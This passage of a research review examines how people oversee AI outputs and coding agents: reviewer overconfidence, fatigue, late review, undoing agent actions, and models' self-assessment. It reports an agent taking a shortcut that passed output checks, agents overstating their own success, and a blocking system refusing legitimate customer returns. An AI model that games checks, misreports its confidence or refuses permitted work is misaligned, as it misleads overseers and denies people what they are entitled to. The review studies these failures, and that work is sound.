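### Trust in what a model wrote

Reviewers may also accept an output because an automated system produced it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this automation bias. People trust automated outputs too much and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task, so they don't notice when an output is wrong.

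Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers could judge assertions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and raises an error if the condition is false. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with an assertion about its result, and had to say whether the assertion was correct. One function returned the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. Its faulty assertion looked plausible but failed when the first list contained the same item twice.

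The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Half the assertions were incorrect, so the rarity of errors can't explain why the programmers missed so many.

Some of the assertions came with an explanatory comment, but comments did not improve accuracy overall. Programmers who saw a poor comment judged less accurately than those who saw an exact one, and were more confident than those who saw no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99). A fluent explanation can therefore make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate, which is a problem for any system that attaches a model's summary to each output.

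The experiment did not include assertions written by people, so it can't show whether programmers are more lenient towards models. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to test whether the supposed author of code affects how engineers review it. The 32 software engineers reviewed four files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. The engineers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change. The study did not measure how many faults the engineers found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. But the result counts against the idea that people skim code simply because they believe a model wrote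 it.

### How people check a coding agent

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study in which 36 people each supervised an agent on six short Python tasks. For two tasks the agent wrote correct code, for two it wrote code with an error that made the automatic checks fail, and for two it wrote code with a silent defect that passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

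Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the agent's code had to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Similarly, the date function gives the right answer for most dates but not for 31 January. The table shows how far participants got with the silent defects.

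| Stage | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| All silent defects | 71 |
| Participant did more than the required check | 65 |
| Participant examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28. Most participants checked the code, but in 23 cases they made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or telling the agent to check its work. In five cases they misread the evidence they had. A record that someone reviewed an output is therefore weak evidence that they could have found the error.

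The 39% depends on the study's tasks and participants, so it isn't a general detection rate for human review. Participants fixed 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The tasks were also short and artificial, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds in most controlled studies of oversight. Professionals reviewing code they know might do much better, though they would also have more code to read. Still, the study suggests that 80% is optimistic for errors that pass the automatic tests.

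### Does slower review find more?

Participants in the same study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. That fits the common advice to read code slowly, but it doesn't show that reading slowly helped them find more defects, because fixing a defect after finding it also takes time.

Typing records show that participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't fix it. This is some evidence that the extra minutes didn't go mainly into rewriting the code by hand. Participants may have been reading and thinking during the pauses, although they may have spent some of them waiting for the agent. Researchers would have to set the time limit at random to measure the effect of speed properly.

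Suppose the team hurries and reads 100 random outputs in the time it used to spend on 50, and its detection rate drops from 80% to 30%. On average, it would then catch a quarter fewer problems despite reading twice as many outputs.

50 careful reviews: 149 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 6.0 units of harm prevented

100 hurried reviews: 149 × 0.10 × 0.3 = 4.5 units

Reading twice as many outputs is worthwhile only if reviewers still find more than 40% of the errors. This break-even rate is higher when the team chooses well what to read, because the first 50 reviews then cover more of the important outputs. The table assumes the total review time stays the same.

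| Way of choosing | Careful reviews | Hurried reviews | Break-even detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50 | 100 | 40% |
| From the first reader's flags | 50 | All 82.5 | 48% |
| From the gate's list | 50 | All 60 | 67% |
| Perfect foresight of importance | 50 | 100 | 78% |

With perfect foresight, the first 50 reviews already include all 20 critical outputs, so hurrying to cover more gains almost nothing. If the team slowed down, reading only 25 outputs but finding 90% of their errors, it would prevent 90.2 units instead of 81.2. A team that is good at choosing outputs should therefore spend more time on each one, though the case for covering more is stronger when a team chooses at random.

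### A model of a tiring reviewer

The calculation above treats every review in a week as equally good. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who gets worse with each extra request. The simulation uses 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan classed 83 as dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should not go ahead at all. Fixed rules or a language model give each action a risk score. Actions that score at or above a threshold go to the reviewer, and the rest go ahead without review.

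The chance that the reviewer judges an action correctly is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points per review, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when sending all |
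|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the best policy sends 80 of the 125 actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones still get through. Sending all 125 raises that to 57%. More oversight makes the system less safe here because the extra actions include harmless ones, which tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive.

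This is a simulation, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to real reviewers. The finding that a middle share is best follows from that curve, as Turan acknowledges. The curve also overstates how well reviewers do at the start, because real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. There is evidence that users of coding tools stop paying close attention to approval requests. This makes some decline plausible, but it doesn't establish how steep the decline is or when it starts.

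The result also depends on the order of the reviews, because in the formula an extra review affects only the reviews that come after it. If the reviewer started with the riskiest actions, adding less risky ones at the end could not make the earlier judgements worse, and the reviewer would still catch a fifth of any dangerous actions among those added. Sending everything would then be at least as safe as sending 64%. People can easily sort a week's code changes by risk before reviewing them, but sorting is often impossible when an agent is waiting for permission to act. The model therefore supports limiting live approval requests more strongly than it supports limiting a queue that people can sort.

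Turan also measured agreement about which actions are risky among three simulated reviewers, a language model playing cautious, pragmatic and compliance-minded people. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was 0.52, which indicates moderate agreement. The pragmatic reviewer classed 87 of the 125 actions as safe and the cautious one only 45. This illustrates how much a reviewer's tolerance for risk could matter, but it doesn't measure how much people disagree.

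### What overseers do in a laboratory

In real work, overseers often have to decide what counts as an error, whereas experiments and simulations usually define it in advance. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. The scientists ran the agents on set tasks and examined the outputs and logs afterwards, rather than watching them continuously.

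One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. The agent should have calculated the averages for each fly and then averaged across the group. When the team examined the agent's method, it found that the agent had used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the results fell within the permitted range and would have passed a check of the output. On another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

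This is a problem for the third view's suggestion that testing a final result can replace reading the work behind it. A single test may pass by luck. Testing the agent's method on several groups of flies would have made a lucky pass less likely.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong. This check takes a few seconds and can avoid a long review, but it can't catch everything. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

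Reading everything the agent did is seldom a realistic alternative. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents with two city names. A reviewer who wanted to follow every step would have had to read the equivalent of a research paper.

The laboratory team also debated how much of the method to specify in advance. Detailed instructions leave the agent fewer chances to choose a bad method, but someone has to write them, and the team worried that the instructions would give away the solution to the tests. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with minimal instructions than with detailed ones, which cost more to run. Passi and Singh chose these cases to illustrate problems of oversight, so the cases don't indicate how often such errors occur. But they show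 that a reviewer's knowledge of the subject can matter more than the number of steps they inspect.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Breaks have the best experimental support. Mackworth found that a half-hour break or a telephone interruption could reduce or remove the decline in detections, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. These experiments used monitoring tasks, so the results may not apply to reviewing AI outputs, but short review sessions are easy to try.

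Rotating reviewers would give them similar breaks, as long as the next person understands the work. This is hard to arrange in software, where people who already know the code do most of the reviewing. Having reviewers alternate between review and other work may therefore be more practical than passing the queue to a colleague from another team.

The case for giving reviewers fewer outputs and more time is plausible but less direct. It is partly based on Dissanayake and colleagues' study, where the link between time and detection may not be causal. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, and slowing the agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds it. A team needs to know how its detection rate changes with load to set that maximum well.

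A review team could get that information by putting known errors into its queue, much as airports add images of fake weapons to luggage scans to check whether screeners notice them. Reid and colleagues recommend this, but they give no data on how well it works. If the team in the example used 5 of its 50 weekly reviews for test errors, it would have 50 results after ten weeks. If it caught 40 of them, its estimated detection rate would be 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a rate of 40%, but not a drop from 80% to 75%.

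The tests would use a tenth of the review budget, so to make up for that through better reviewing alone, they would have to raise the detection rate by at least a ninth, for instance from 60% to 67%. They might do so because test errors make errors more common in the queue and let the team tell reviewers at once what they missed. Mackworth found that feedback reduced the decline in vigilance. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group included only six people, but if the effect of a failure fades that quickly, occasional test errors would do little to keep reviewers alert.

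Test errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer may learn to spot swapped variable names while still missing a misunderstanding of what the customer wanted. Reid and colleagues also suggest having people re-examine some past outputs with plenty of time, then comparing what they find with what the original reviewers caught under a normal load. This method uses real errors from the team's own work, but it can't count those that both reviews miss.

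Giving reviewers AI help has had mixed results. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI assistance increased the workload of people trying to understand code, regardless of the code's size or their experience, because they had to check the assistant's answers as well as the code. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface for checking an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate. Faster checking is still useful if accuracy does not fall, because the team can review more outputs or spend the time saved on harder ones.

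Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the model's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before or while they receive a model's advice. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos which found that such methods can reduce overreliance on AI. The results with poor comments on assertions also support this approach, since a reviewer who has not yet read a misleading explanation can't be misled by it. However, the reviewer has to work through the output without help first, which may be too slow for routine changes.

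This method is hard to combine with the fifth view, because the reviewer can infer that a model objected to any output in the queue. The team could hide the model's reasons until the reviewer has recorded a verdict, and mix in the random unflagged outputs that it needs to check anyway.

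## Does a late review come in time?

Even a reviewer who finds every error cannot prevent harm that has already happened. The third view therefore depends on how much damage an unread output can do before it reaches a gate and how much of that damage people can undo.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes by what it takes to undo them:

| Class | Example | What undoing it takes |
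|---|---|---|
| No outside effect | Reading a file | Nothing |
| Reversible | Creating a file | Deleting the file |
| Repairable at a cost | Booking a ticket | Cancelling it and paying a fee |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of some data | Nothing will restore it |

They point out that better planning or a more capable model can only help the agent avoid or delay an action, and cannot undo the consequences once the agent has taken it.

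Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide the third class into repairs with a known, limited cost and repairs that need a person, an outside organisation or an unpredictable amount of work. They call an action fully reversible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever is responsible has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

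Disclosed information fails the third condition. A company can delete a customer list that an agent posted publicly, but it can't find every copy or make readers forget what they saw. Decisions are also hard to undo. If a director signs a contract because of a faulty analysis, correcting the analysis leaves the contract in force, and the losing bidder may have taken other work by then. AI agents have the same problem. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) notes that correcting what an agent believes does not undo the changes its earlier actions made.

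An output can also become harder to undo over time. The team could have deleted the date function on its first day and lost only a calendar feature. After the missed February bills, the company could still charge customers late, but it would have to work out who was affected, answer complaints and repair the billing code.

### How compensating transactions work

Database researchers have studied repairs of this kind since the 1980s. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long task into steps and giving each step a compensating transaction, a second action that cancels the step's effect. If the task cannot finish, the system runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps in reverse order.

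Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, apply this to AI agents. Suppose an agent has to book a flight, a hotel and a car:

1. Developers pair each booking tool with a cancellation tool. If they haven't, a language model looks for a suitable pair.
2. The agent books the flight, and the system logs the action and its confirmation number.
3. The agent books the hotel, and the system logs that too.
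4. The car booking fails. The system tries again if the fault looks temporary, and then looks for an alternative.
5. If neither works, the system goes backwards through the log, cancelling first the hotel and then the flight.
6. The system tells the agent what it has cancelled, so that the agent doesn't continue as if the trip were booked.

The reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. Compensation also differs from restoring a saved copy. Suppose a flight has 40 free seats, then the agent books one and another customer books one, leaving 38. Restoring the saved count of 40 would erase the other customer's booking, whereas cancelling the agent's seat correctly gives 39.

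Perera and colleagues tested their system on a task in which an agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, their system succeeded in two of three runs and a rival system in one. Ordinary agents failed every time, even with instructions on how to recover. With GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but the failures suggest that a team shouldn't count on an agent to undo its own actions.

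If the system finds no way to undo an action, it assumes that the action had no side effects. This default is risky because irreversible actions also have no undo. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat any unrecognised action as irreversible. Even when an undo exists, it may never run if the server crashes. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues observe that many developers can write and test a saga, but few get it to handle a crash correctly.

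The larger limitation for late review is that compensation usually starts when a step reports a failure. The date function returned a date every time and never reported a failure. A reviewer who found the bug months later would need someone to have kept a log of which customers it affected.

### What tests of undoing have found

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use. They classed 333 as having no outside effect and 115 of the other 203, more than half, as irreversible. Anthropic found that under 1% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. Both findings can be true, because agents may rarely use the irreversible tools. The ratings are uncertain. When Sufi re-rated 148 of the tools with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 were more severe.

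They then replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when a rule based on these classes would have required approval. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their rule would have required approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. But all 11 extra cases came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. The classes did not reduce the number of approvals people had to give in this test, since the two rules required approval almost equally often on runs without an attack (1,904 and 1,895 times).

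The experiments on undoing actions are more informative about late review. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the version saved before the agent's edit removed both changes. Merging the versions kept the colleague's paragraph, but if both had changed the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict. In another test, the agent saved a change to a code repository and a colleague then saved another. The standard undo command removed the colleague's change and left the agent's in place.

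Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to expose problems, so the cases don't show how often undoing fails. But a later review gives other people more time to build on the output, which makes such conflicts more likely. Zhai and colleagues suggest limiting the damage by going back only to the first action that conflicts with the new instructions. In their simulated tasks, this worked about as well as starting again and wasted about a fifteenth as many completed steps.

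Another approach is to block actions that an agent could not undo. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, before each action that would change something, looks for a sequence of steps to undo it. The system gives each step a score from 0 to 1 and uses the lowest as the score for the whole sequence. If it finds no complete sequence, or the score is below 0.8, it refuses the action.

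POLAR was tested with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two that had scored highest without POLAR did worse. Five of the six did worse on the shop tasks, where POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may have been entitled to request.

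Even the airline gains may come from blocking changes in general rather than from checking whether they can be undone. In a follow-up test with one model, Kang and colleagues removed so many of the undo rules that POLAR blocked nearly every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Task scores also don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented. Customers sometimes want an irreversible action, so reversibility is a better guide to when a person should review an action than to whether an agent may take it.

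Few researchers have built ways to undo the effects of an agent's mistaken memories or records. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on the memory and other information that agents keep between tasks. Of these, 269 involved retrieving stored information, but only 27 offered any form of rollback. None of them reported how often recovery succeeded after information became corrupted, or what resources it required.

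The figure of 27 combines three abilities: correcting a stored fact, reversing a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues think the last is rarer still. They searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so they probably did not miss a large body of it, though their collection is not exhaustive. For now, a team that plans to review late has to test its own ability to recover.

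### When waiting is cheaper

Whether to delay review depends on how many reviews the delay avoids and how much harm happens in the meantime. Suppose an early review takes q hours and a share g of outputs eventually reaches a gate. A late review takes k times as long, because the reviewer has to reconstruct what the author was trying to do. Each output contains an error with probability p, and an error in an output that reaches a gate causes a loss of L hours before the output gets there.

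Reviewing everything at once costs q per output. If the team waits, it pays only for the share g that reaches a gate. For each of those, it spends kq on the review and loses pL on average to errors that have already done damage. Waiting is therefore cheaper when

g(kq + pL) < q

In the example, 60 of 1,000 outputs reach the gate, so g = 0.06. Suppose an early review takes 1 hour, a late one takes 2, and 5% of outputs contain an error.

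| Loss per error before the gate | Late reviews, per output | Earlier losses, per output | Total, compared with 1 hour for early review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 293 hours | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 400 hours | 0.12 | 1.20 | 1.32 |

The total hours for waiting are less than half those for early review when L is 100 hours, but about a third higher when L is 400. The totals are equal when L is about 293 hours. Doubling the hours for a late review hardly affects these totals, because so few outputs ever need one.

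The rule assumes that both reviews find the error. If both find only 80% of errors, early review prevents less of the loss, and the break-even point rises to about 367 hours. If the late reviewer finds more errors because the output's use is clear by then, that favours waiting even more.

The rule also assumes that outputs which never reach a gate do no harm. This assumption matters more, because those outputs make up 94% of the total. With L at 100 hours, early review would take less time overall if each error in them wasted just over 12 hours on average. The rule also assumes that the team has time to review everything right away. A team that can read only 50 outputs in 1,000 should set q to the value of what its reviewers could otherwise have done with the hour.

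A single average for L can also be misleading. If 99 errors in 100 do no harm before the gate and the other causes a loss of 10,000 hours, the average is 100 hours and, under the rule, review would wait. It would be better to apply the rule separately to each class of action, reviewing payments and public posts before they take effect and letting internal drafts wait.

### The value of keeping options open

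Economists have studied a similar choice, whether to develop land now or wait. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the argument using two periods. A developer can wait, learn more, and still build in the second period, but can't restore the land after building in the first.

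Suppose that building is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 compared with leaving the land alone. A developer who decides now would build, for an average gain of 2. A developer who waits to find out would build only in the good case, for an average gain of 0.5 × 10 = 5. The difference of 3 is the option value, which the OECD describes as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

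Waiting also means giving up any earnings from the first period. If building now would earn an additional 4 during that period, its total would be 6, and the developer should build even though waiting would still provide information worth 3. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, similarly separates the value of learning from the net value of postponing. Fisher points out that postponing gains nothing if the developer learns nothing in the meantime.

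This argument supports holding work at a gate until someone has reviewed what it depends on, because the company can still decide not to send the bills. But it doesn't support leaving an output unread while people use it. Each new use makes the output harder to withdraw, so the company loses options while it waits. So the argument supports the third view only if the gate comes before the irreversible step.

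### Harm before the gate in the example

Waiting for the gate prevents 68 units of harm only if none of that harm occurs before the gate. If a quarter of it does, waiting prevents 68 × 0.75 = 51 units.

| Share of harm before the gate | Harm that waiting prevents |
|---|---|
| None | 68 |
| A quarter | 51 |
| Half | 34 |
| Three quarters | 17 |

At a quarter, the gate does about as well as the fifth view's first reader, which prevents 50.6 units of harm. At half, it only matches the better risk score. Both comparisons assume that reviews guided by the first reader or the risk score happen before any harm occurs.

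The team may be able to do better by splitting its reviews. Suppose that five of the 20 critical outputs do all their harm immediately, for instance by sending payments, while the other 15 do none before the gate. A rule based on the class of action picks out those five, along with five harmless outputs from the gate's list. Reviewing these ten immediately prevents 20.2 units. The other 40 reviews go to a random selection of the 50 outputs left on the list and prevent 49.1 units, for a total of 69.3. The rule only has to identify which outputs can do serious damage straight away, not predict which functions other developers will later reuse.

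### Ways to buy time

The simplest way to reduce early harm is to change the order of the work. An agent sending 200 emails can draft them all first, so a person can read a few before any go out. Zhai and colleagues recommend moving irreversible steps later and giving tools a way to cancel or correct what they do.

In a staged release, a team gives new work to a small share of users before everyone else. If losses rise in proportion to the number of users, releasing to 10% of them until the review cuts L from 400 hours to 40. The left side of the waiting rule then falls from 1.32 to 0.24, and waiting becomes the better choice. It would remain so even if staging added up to about three quarters of an hour of work per output.

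A small release can miss a rare error, though. If one customer in 365 signed up on 31 January, a trial with 100 customers has a 24% chance of including such a customer, while a trial with 1,000 has a 94% chance. The trial would also have to run through February, and somebody would have to notice that a bill was missing. Some losses also don't shrink with the number of users, because a single reader can make a secret public.

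A fixed delay, like the one Meta's RADAR imposes before it lands a change, gives people time to object before an action takes effect. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a more flexible version, in which a control system can defer an action until some condition holds. For example, a payment could wait until someone has reviewed the code that calculated the amount. Tallam has not yet tested the full design with live agents.

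Delays do the most harm when the work is urgent or other work is waiting for it. Holding a security fix for two days leaves the flaw open two days longer. If other agents treat a held change as final, a reviewer who rejects it will also have to deal with everything they have built on it. If nobody reads or tests the output during a delay, the delay does all this harm without making errors more likely to be found.

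## Can models tell which of their outputs matter?

Asking the model that produced an output is the easiest way to get advice on whether a person should read it. To give useful advice, the model has to judge whether the output is wrong, judge how much an error would matter, and report both judgements candidly. A model can do one of these without the others. The agent that wrote the date function may have been candid, but it missed the bug and had no way to find out about billing.

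### Whether agents know when they have failed

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of demanding changes to real code. They gave each finished patch and its task to a second agent, built on the same model, and asked it for the probability that the patch was correct. This agent could read the code but not run it.

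They measured discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average prediction | AUROC, finished patch | AUROC, before work began | AUROC, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
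| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

All three models' predicted success rates were at least twice their actual rates, and their estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones. With only 100 tasks, the margins of error are wide (0.46 to 0.70 for GPT's 0.58), so the differences between columns could be due to chance.

Still, all three models oddly did slightly better before any code had been written. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the agent more confident. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it did not have the exact name of an underlying setting. After reading a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

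Asking Claude for its confidence during the work did not help much either. Its average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Requesting human review whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted both kinds of run.

Telling the agent to look for bugs had mixed results. One patch added a book identifier to the data a library website fetched. An ordinary reviewing agent gave the patch an 85% chance of success, while an agent told to find problems noticed that a later step would drop the identifier and gave the patch a 25% chance. Across all tasks, the instruction lowered Claude's and Gemini's estimates more for failed patches than for successful ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. It lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount for both. It also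 raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52.

### Why recalibration doesn't improve the queue

A team can correct overconfidence without another agent. If patches that a model rates at 80% are right 40% of the time, the team can read every 80% as 40%. Platt scaling does this by fitting a smooth curve from stated confidence to actual success. It cut the average gap between confidence and success in GPT's ordinary estimates from 42 percentage points to 1, whereas the instruction to find bugs cut it only to 30.

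But the curve changes the numbers without changing their order. If a bad patch had a higher estimate than a good one before the correction, it still does afterwards, so AUROC stays at 0.58. The correction would help a model decide whether its confidence is below the escalation threshold, but it wouldn't help a team with a fixed number of reviews choose which outputs to read first.

*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a statistical predictor of task outcomes had an average calibration gap of only 1.5 percentage points but an AUROC of 0.481, no better than chance. About 94% of the tasks had the same outcome, so a predictor could be well calibrated by giving that outcome a probability of about 94% every time. In the example with 1,000 outputs, a model that assigned 95% confidence to every output would also be perfectly calibrated.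 Reviewers could not use its confidence to decide which outputs to read first, so 50 reviews would prevent the same 6 units of harm as random selection.

The next table shows the benefit of better ranking if people read the 50 outputs that the model rated most doubtful. It assumes that the model's ratings for sound and faulty outputs follow bell curves of equal width, and that the model has no information about importance.

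| AUROC | Errors among the 50 outputs | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.58 | 4.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.64 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| 0.77 | 12.0 | 28.6 |
| 0.90 | 23.1 | 55.1 |

The best AUROC in Kaddour and colleagues' main comparison is 0.64. Review guided by predictions at that level prevents more than twice as much harm as random review, but less than half as much as review guided by the better risk score. Matching that score's 33.7 units of harm prevented would require an AUROC of about 0.8.

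### Have newer models improved?

The three models in that study are now well behind the best ones, but a later test of a coding agent gave a similar result. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.57 for the agent's stated confidence. A small second model, trained to imitate the agent, reached 0.77 using only the agent's text. Its scores were not calibrated probabilities, but that matters little for ordering a review queue. But when the researchers used the score as an automatic veto, the agent's success rate fell from 49% to 44% on one benchmark and from 64% to 63% on another. The score therefore looks more useful for deciding what people read first than for blocking work without them. Because the score came from a second model, it is also little evidence of what the agent itself could report.

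The best evidence on the newest models concerns factual questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test by the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, asks difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The original version had 6,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2025) penalised wrong answers because a test without a penalty rewards models for attempting every question. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions.

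In the October 2026 version, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in October, answering 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrong, or roughly two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Knowing more facts evidently does not make a model better at recognising which ones it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy in November was second only to Claude Fable 5.2's. That accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-6.2 Astra guesses.

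The rate can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had dropped from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. That report used the older set of questions, so the 51% is not comparable with the October figures.

A model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate does not prove good self-knowledge. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the other 37%. If it treated its work the same way, it would ask for review of more than a third of its outputs. How useful that would be depends on how many of the declined questions it could have answered.

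Models also sometimes underrate themselves. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to estimate their accuracy in each of 20 academic subjects, then compared the estimates with their actual scores on multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.7 underestimated itself by an average of 22.5 percentage points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 68 points. These questions were much easier than the coding tasks, and most of the newer models got over 90% right, so the same cautious or confident habits could produce opposite errors in the two studies.

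GPT-5.4's estimates were less than one point too high on average, but even after correcting for that, they were off by 19.5 points for a typical subject. Some of this error is due to chance, because each session had only 50 questions, or two or three per subject. Still, the result is a reason for caution if a team plans to review a model's work in the fields where the model's own estimates are lowest.

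Past performance was not a reliable guide either. Yin and colleagues tested six combinations of model and set-up, using results on four questions in each subject to predict results on the next four. Subject-by-subject records predicted better than a single overall average in only two of the six cases, and the models' own estimates predicted better than that average in one. Four questions is a very small sample, so a team with hundreds of checked outputs in each field might do better.

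### Noticing an error while making it

A model might do better if it reported its confidence as it worked, before a polished result could raise that confidence. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) tested this with four small open models on mathematics problems. After each step, the model stated how confident it was in that step and in the whole solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first mistake, using the reference solution.

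The models' average confidence in the step containing that mistake was between 95.3% and 99.9%. Confidence in the solution fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of first mistakes in one model and at no more than 1.6% in the others. AUROC for steps at the same position in a solution was between 0.500 and 0.561. Counting the steps did better, at 0.69 to 0.74, because a solution is more likely to have gone wrong the longer it continues.

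The models did respond to doubt that came from elsewhere. When Theron replaced the stated confidence at the faulty step with 10%, they reached the right answer more often than when Theron replaced it with 95%, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. But the same change at a sound step made them abandon good reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the success rate after a faulty step by 10.2 points and lowered it after a sound one by 13.0. Doubt from an outside checker would therefore help that model only if

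share of flags that are correct > 13.0 ÷ (10.2 + 13.0) = 56%

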